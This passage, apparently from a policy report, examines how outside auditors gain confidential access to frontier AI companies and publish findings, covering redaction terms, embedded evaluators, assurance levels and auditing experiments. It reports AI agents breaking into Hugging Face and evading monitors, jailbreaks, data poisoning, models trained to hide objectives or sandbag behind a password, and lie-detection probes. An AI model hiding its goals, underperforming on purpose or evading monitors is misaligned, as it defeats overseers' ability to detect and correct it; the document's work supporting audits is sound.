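The most troubling term is the right to leave. According to Secure AI Now, any company could exit with no public record that it had taken part. In the invented audit, suppose Dunne reads its private report, sees its coverage of 25 per cent and withdraws. The average for the remaining three companies is 85 per cent instead of 70, and the auditor can no longer report that one developer barely monitors its agents. Every figure in the public report is still correct, but monitoring looks much better than it did with Dunne included, and readers have no way of knowing that a fourth company was involved.

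Letting companies leave silently also weakens the rule against company approval. A company that cannot strike out a damaging sentence can threaten to leave, and the auditor must then either cut the sentence or lose that company's evidence. The strength of this threat depends on how late a company may leave. A company that must decide before it sees any findings has little leverage.

This right matters because outsiders can't distinguish a company that withdrew from one that never joined, so they can't know whether any company used it. For example, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists Amazon, along with the other four, among the companies with which METR has run pilot projects on risk assessment. Amazon may have taken part in a different project, and nothing in the article suggests that it withdrew from this one.

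Silent exit is defensible because this was a pilot, none of the companies had to take part, and a lawyer would more easily agree to an experiment that the company could abandon. Charnock and colleagues describe a better compromise for audits of one company, in which the company may block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. Applied to a group, that rule would at least let readers count the companies that had left. It would also discourage companies from leaving, because readers would wonder what the auditor had found.

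A consortium would need to repeat the exercise to stay useful, because METR expected larger and more robust rogue deployments to become more plausible within months. METR says the pilot showed how an auditor could assess companies periodically. But its later exercise, from August to October 2026, led to the report on Anthropic's pace of development rather than a second joint report on the four companies.

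### Trends without model names

The UK AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It drew on about two years of tests of more than thirty models, including some tested before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The report gives its main results without model names. For example, models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, but the report doesn't show how any particular company's model did.

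The institute's experts tested safeguards by trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, in this case about biology. It took them about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Legislators can learn from these results that companies can make safeguards much harder to break, and that at least one developer had released a model with weak ones. The drawback of this approach is that buyers can't tell which model to avoid, because the results don't name the models.

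Results are harder to identify among thirty models than among four companies, though not by as much as the numbers suggest. Only a handful of companies make the most capable models, and their release dates are public, so an informed reader can narrow down the candidates for the model released six months after the other. The institute also publishes some results under the model's name. For example, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a committee of the US Congress, cites the institute's evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A reader can try to match a named result like that to a point on an anonymous chart.

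The trends report also covers less of what happens inside companies than METR's does. Its strength is measuring models and their safeguards, often over many generations, whereas METR also looked at how companies used and monitored their own agents.

### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the kind of interface that customers use, with some outer safeguards relaxed to keep them from interfering with the tests. Neither company gave the other its model weights or internal incident records.

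Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. Buyers can use results this specific, because a model that often refuses and a model that often makes things up suit different jobs.

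However, each company tested its competitor's models with tests it had developed while building its own, and Anthropic cautioned against reading the results as an exact comparison. No independent auditor checked whether either company had chosen tests on which its own models did well. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month, so the named results covered an older generation of models.

Naming the companies was fairly easy because their models were already on sale. Any customer could have run many of the same tests, and a determined rival could have learned most of what the companies revealed.

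### Warnings that stay among members

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to voluntarily share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances unique to frontier AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

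The vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The exchange also covers dangers to the public from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced hacking, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. If Brook finds a way around its own safeguards, it can warn Arden before someone tries the same method there.

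Companies have good reason to share this sort of safety data directly. A jailbreak often works on several developers' models, so a company loses little by describing one and may get a useful warning in return. A company has a less obvious reason to disclose that its own agents evaded a monitor, unless it thinks its rivals' monitors have the same flaw. Because the agreement is not an audit, no inspector checks members' logs for embarrassing incidents they haven't reported.

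The Forum publishes general material about capabilities, risks and safety practices on its website but keeps the exchange private. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked in his testimony for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also argued for strengthening existing channels because that would be faster than building new institutions. That makes sense for urgent warnings about an attack, but it would do little for outsiders who want to know whether the companies' own safeguards work.

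All four companies in METR's assessment belong to the Forum, so they have accepted both arrangements. They send some warnings directly to rivals, but for the assessment they showed their unreleased models to METR and not to one another. The four designs compare as follows.

| Design | What an intermediary sees | What rivals see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company assessment | Internal models, questionnaire answers and some private incident reports; at Anthropic, the monitors from inside | The public report | A joint conclusion, some details under company names, and appendices that companies could redact |
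| UK AI Security Institute's trends report | Models, some of them before release | The public report | Trends and individual results, mostly without model names |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual tests | There is no intermediary | Each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Results under model names |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | The Forum runs the channel but audits nobody | Whatever a member chooses to send | General papers and updates about the channel |

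## What may outside evaluators see and publish at AI companies?

Two of the four companies in METR's pilot, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but on quite different terms. At Anthropic, six METR employees can see most of what the company's own risk assessors see, and METR can publish its conclusions without approval. At OpenAI, four organisations each study a narrower question using selected material, and they publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Each agreement covers a single company, whereas a consortium's auditor would need terms like these from every member. Any conclusion it drew about the whole group could be no firmer than its evidence on the least open member.

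### Testing one model at a time

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it gave METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates to test before release. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model, so the public read the evaluators' work largely as OpenAI chose to present it.

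By June 2026, METR was publishing its own account of such tests, with restrictions. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chains of thought and updated answers to its questionnaire. It used the models through an interface, so it didn't need to hold the weights. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, a condition METR stated at the top. Because a communications team protects a company's reputation as well as its secrets, readers can't tell from an approved text which of the two the team was protecting.

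METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. This kind of review is a useful check on a company's reasoning, but a reviewer who works from documents and answers can easily miss a problem that nobody at the company has noticed.

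### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behavior, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation, including how access and redaction worked in practice.

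The investigation covered seven questions and a period that OpenAI set, from 26 June to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The researchers could therefore report what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, which the researchers did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

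The first visit lasted two days, from 29 to 31 July. The researchers then sent OpenAI a report in which they raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On that visit they learned that a word they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days, as first planned, they would not have received the fuller data or corrected this mistake. An auditor with a fixed visit and no right to return would probably publish some mistakes of this kind.

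OpenAI eventually shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, too many for three people to read closely. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some quantities and part of one agent's name. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

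That statement is sensible and easy to provide. Readers can use it to judge whether the argument is intact, and it doesn't reveal to a competitor what is missing. Readers still have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important. The researchers acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the text, though they stand by their substantive claims. Better wording in a contract would not remove this pressure, because it comes from the company's freedom not to invite them again.

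### Promises in September, bargaining in October

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The team would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trained its models and the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

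Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to the Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI added that companies should be able to protect sensitive information and should agree with evaluators on scope and access before testing.

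In a public letter that month, evaluators asked for, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A company can retaliate just by choosing a different evaluator for its next model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

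On 13 October, Reuters reported that the companies had been asking for much more control than their promises implied. Two people with knowledge of the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

The sources are anonymous, but the companies disputed only part of their account. Anthropic denied that the description fitted *all* of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted approval over *full texts*. Anthropic added that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made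 major redactions.

The disagreement is largely about who decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Most technology company contracts include such clauses, and they do little harm when the other party is a caterer or a software supplier. But an evaluator working inside a company learns almost everything in confidence. If "confidential" means anything the company has not made public, the evaluator needs the company's consent to publish its report.

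### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish evidence and conclusions instead of the material itself.

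Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is at the third level, which combines employee-like access with much the same publication rights as the second.

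SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for an organisation that has never handled a company's secrets, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable in its first review, when the company is deciding whether to move it up a tier.

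According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's team has desks and company hardware at Anthropic, which encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks (the risks of models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The team cannot see model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material such as exchanges with lawyers.

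Customer data and lawyers' letters would rarely decide a question about AI risk, but a model's architecture sometimes does, as it did for METR's four-company finding on hidden reasoning. Anthropic excludes architecture because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. For a finding like the one on hidden reasoning, Anthropic could probably give a short answer without sharing the model's full architecture.

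METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. It can insist on a cut that METR thinks goes too far, and METR's remedy is to object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are an improvement on the Hugging Face terms, under which OpenAI could remove anything non-public. Fixed categories give an evaluator firmer grounds to dispute a cut than a general right to redact does.

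A month before Anthropic published these terms, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it examines, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those staff. He argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to decline the job.

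The point about social ties is fair, though it would apply to most people who know enough about frontier models to examine them. Money seems a smaller worry. METR takes no fees for its assessments, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to its list of publications. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and whom the banks cannot ask to leave, but it concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

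Since the announcement, METR has also published work on Anthropic under older terms. Its misalignment review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, came out on 20 October, five days after the company promised not to veto the embedded team's findings. A second review, of the section on automated research in the same August risk report, followed on 5 November. The two organisations can evidently have several agreements at once, so readers have to check the terms of each report separately.

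### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include versions of models saved at different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff.

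| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Duration and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on selected models and data |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
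| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing, as Mowshowitz also observes. The other three could give the public new information, and Apollo has described its terms in the most detail.

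Apollo will test the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke models to try, that models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess, which should keep readers from assuming that a subject the report omits raised no concerns.

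OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Charnock and colleagues had proposed nearly the same rule.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, lists the permitted grounds as technical infeasibility, security risks and the protection of intellectual property. Withholding deserves more attention than the redaction rule because Apollo can only guess at the contents of a file it never received, whereas it has read any passage that OpenAI cuts from a draft and can tell readers whether the loss matters.

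OpenAI also limits Apollo's contact with staff, approving in advance which employees the team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

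Suppose Calder, the developer in the earlier example whose monitor missed a whole computing cluster, had signed these terms, and an approved engineer mentioned the cluster to the assessor. If the assessor has the logs, it can verify the gap and publish it. Otherwise, it has to ask Calder to confirm the gap in writing. If Calder refuses, the public learns only that the company would not confirm something and that this weakens the conclusion about monitoring.

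Requiring a company to confirm formally what its engineers tell an assessor makes the evidence more reliable, because engineers misremember things and pass on rumours. It also makes the company answerable for the facts. But the company learns from the request what its engineer has been talking about, so an employee who is worried about a safety problem may decide to keep quiet.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to make other employees more cautious with outsiders. An assessor cannot measure this effect because it does not hear from employees who decide not to speak.

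### Is this "employee-like" access?

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, and that a team hired for a specific job doesn't meet that standard.

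In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wrote that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen for their importance to the main safety claims.

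A narrow scope lets an assessor answer one well-defined question thoroughly, without reading thousands of messages about unreleased products, most of them irrelevant to safety and some valuable to a rival. Access to Slack would help an assessor find problems that nobody had thought to put in the scope, but Slack is also the hardest source to search without seeing secrets.

The more serious gap, which Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check came first in Amodei's description of the evaluators' role. Giving Apollo a Slack account would not fix this unless OpenAI also widened Apollo's task. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements as voluntary on OpenAI's part and as valuable work by credible organisations. He objects that they do not keep the promise, and OpenAI's reply does not really show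 that they do.

### Common terms for a group

As OpenAI says, companies and evaluators have not agreed on a standard for embedded work. The closest thing to an agreed standard for outside evaluations in general is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The autumn agreements do best on transparency, since METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI can both tell readers when a redaction matters. They are less convincing on independence, because Anthropic's first tier, in which the company approves the report, is hard to reconcile with strict independence.

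The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own industry body, described a more modest role for outsiders. Its report presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement a developer's expertise "where appropriate". The developer's internal team assesses what a model can do and whether the safeguards suffice, and outsiders can support it at either stage. Apollo's and Transluce's work at OpenAI fits this description closely, because each will check particular claims or tests. METR's role at Anthropic goes further, because METR can report on incidents and the company's behavior.

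METR's October proposal for developers would suit a consortium better. It calls for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's terms largely provide that openness, but they are hard to reconcile with private interviews because OpenAI controls who speaks to the team.

METR now works at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring, similar to its earlier one at Anthropic. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research found a number of new vulnerabilities. A joint report could therefore compare weaknesses in the two companies' monitoring using the same kind of evidence. It could not yet cover whether both companies keep their safety commitments, because METR has the task of checking this at Anthropic but no assessor has that task at OpenAI.

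A right of approval causes more trouble in a group report than in a report on one company. If Brook can approve any report that draws on its data, it can block an average that also covers Arden, Calder and Dunne, wasting their cooperation. A consortium would have to deny every member a right of approval and agree on a single list of what each may redact.

Public objections to redactions would also be somewhat less effective. If Anthropic removes too much from a report about itself, METR can object, and readers know which company to ask. In an aggregate-only report, the auditor could say only that one member had insisted on an unjustified cut, and readers would suspect all four. The consortium could make an exception and name the company, but readers would then guess that the redacted material was about that company.

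## How much confidential access does a sound audit need?

Companies and auditors argue over redactions because the auditor has seen confidential information. An auditor that can answer its question without that information can't leak it and doesn't have to redact it from the report. For most safety questions, an auditor probably doesn't need a copy of the model's weights, but it almost always needs logs, incident records and the right to test the model with its safeguards switched off.

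Access to the model itself comes in three broad grades. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes in the layers between input and output) and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further).

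Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of its internal design. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that attacks using a model's internals work better, that tools for interpreting the internals help diagnose faults, and that fine-tuning can reveal hidden knowledge. Both can be right, since some audits may need more than the minimum. A consortium therefore needs to know which questions require more than black-box access.

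### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels the auditor sees more, takes less on trust and can be more confident in its conclusions. The costs are the group's own loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, plus chains of thought, word probabilities and the option of switching off safety filters; written statements and some interviews | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
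| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across the company | Faults outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
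| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of weights and chips, unannounced visits by independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor's chance of finding Calder's unmonitored computing cluster depends on the audit level. An AAL-1 auditor would accept Calder's figure of 90 per cent largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would check the figure against logs, but would find the gap only if its sample included that cluster. An AAL-3 auditor could examine every cluster. AAL-4 is meant for the possibility that Calder is deliberately hiding the cluster and has doctored its records.

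Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become workable by the middle of the year if there was investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. METR's embedded team at Anthropic already sees more than AAL-1 requires, but not everything auditors could access under AAL-3.

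These levels are based on expert judgement and comparisons with other industries, rather than on counts of the extra faults auditors find at each level. Several authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which assess AI companies. They know the work well, but they stand to gain from deeper access.

The ladder's drawback for confidentiality is that each step up exposes more of the model and more of the company at once, although an auditor who wants Calder's complete logs has no use for its activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, so a company can be generous with one and strict with another. Of the three, extra time often reveals the least. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week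 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer test would have taken more of Anthropic's staff hours and perhaps delayed the launch, but it would probably have revealed few extra secrets.

### What access, data and computing power each buy

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures these trade-offs in three simulated audits. In each one, a small neural network called a probe serves as the auditor. The researchers trained it on examples with known answers, then scored it on new ones. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it got and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

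The fairness audit used 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two classes) trained on synthetic data. The probe had to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, the absolute difference between its average predictions for two groups. A classifier that approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other has a gap of 0.15. Going from 4 to 100 queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving the probe deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

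That makes sense, because the gap depends only on outputs. Suppose an auditor asks *n* questions, half about each group, and compares the shares of yes answers. The standard error of its estimate is at most 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 for 4 questions, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Improving the estimate mostly takes more questions. Answering them exposes little of the design, although a rival with enough of the answers could use them to train an imitation.

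Access mattered most when the company might cheat. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. They scored the probe by how often it rated a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, it scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries.

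Adding the classifier's raw numerical score raised this by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps traces of the real input that later layers lose. Together these gains bring the average to roughly 0.69. Access was decisive, but an auditor with all of this access would still miss many swaps under most of the budgets tested.

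This weakens one of Cen and Alur's arguments for black-box audits, which is that the audits' results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice. They match only if the company passes on the model's actual outputs.

The lie-detection experiments used four openly available language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the model was told to deceive and then gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts. With one, it scored 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts.

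An auditor looking for this kind of lie could therefore ask for access to just one layer. But the models differed. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, where using deeper layers also kept improving the results. A consortium's auditor could get identical access at four companies and still be much surer about one company's model than another's, and a group average would hide that difference.

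The probes did far worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one kind, a model under pressure gives a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. Probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on these lies, and adding hidden layers made the scores slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. An auditor concerned about lies that a model tells without being instructed to should therefore put little weight on the 0.98.

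There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these numbers to frontier audits. The classifiers took only five inputs and had three small hidden layers. The researchers had labelled examples to train the probes on, but an auditor rarely has labelled examples of the lies a company's new model tells. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, so the experiments don't show how much computing power an auditor needs to run thousands of long tasks with AI agents. The probes also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which is much of what human auditors do. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a better method might get more from the same access.

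One proposal is for companies and auditors to negotiate all the terms of an audit together, so that more queries can make up for less access where the task allows it. This works well enough for one company. But in a consortium, if Arden allows extra queries instead of giving access to its hidden layers and Brook does not, the auditor measures the two companies with different methods and then averages results that may not be comparable.

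### Looking for hidden objectives

The most direct evidence for deep access comes from an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025, in which they asked four human teams to find a language model's secret objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired that objective. It was first trained on invented documents that described 52 supposed quirks of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. Further training then taught it to exploit the quirks, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide that it was doing so.

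Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send requests to the model through an API and did not find it.

The result is striking but hard to generalise from, because only one team worked without the extra access. The game also combined two secrets that a company would want to consider separately. The training data described the quirks in plain words, so a team could in principle have found the objective by searching the text, without looking inside the model.

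Later studies have rebuilt the model and replaced the teams with AI agents, but they did not repeat the contest with new human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues recreated the model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that simple black-box methods failed. One internal feature, a pattern of activations, was active when the model exploited a quirk, but it also responded to chemistry and technology. The researchers were unsure whether it would have helped a team. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent chat, data analysis and tools for reading the original model's internals. The agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 42 per cent when many agents pooled their findings.

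In a larger experiment, by contrast, the most successful tool was black-box, meaning it did not use the tested model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings of text and the tested model continued them.

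White-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. The agent often followed false leads from noisy tools or failed to use good ones, so a more skilled investigator might get more from the same access.

The best black-box tools in *AuditBench* need more access than a customer's chat window gives. The auditor has to be able to write the beginning of the model's answer, or give the model raw text without the usual chat format. A company can allow both without showing the auditor any of the model's internals.

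In 2026, Anthropic reported another disappointing result for white-box tools. AI models predicted another model's behaviour no better with any of three tools for reading its activations than with transcripts alone, although each tool had helped in earlier auditing games.

All of this evidence depends on how researchers build their test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a gentler method to retrain 80 models with the same hidden decision rules. When retraining restored more of a model's general ability, a tool that translates activations into words also tended to get better at exposing the rule. Crude training may therefore have made some white-box tools look worse than they are. It can also make them look better, because narrow training sometimes leaves unusually readable traces inside a model. Neither the 2025 game nor *AuditBench* can settle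 how much white-box access would help with a frontier model whose faults arose by accident.

### Looking for hidden abilities

A model may also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Unlike the 2025 game on hidden objectives, this one included ordinary models, so the investigators could also lose by wrongly flagging one as sandbagging.

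After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so it was better at revealing an ability than at proving that a model had hidden it.

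Revealing the ability matters most in an audit of dangerous capabilities. The result is therefore a good argument for giving auditors the right to fine-tune, at least until someone shows that a less intrusive method works as well. However, it comes from only one game, and a model that hides its abilities to pursue its own goals might be harder to unlock than one with a password.

### Which secrets can stay closed?

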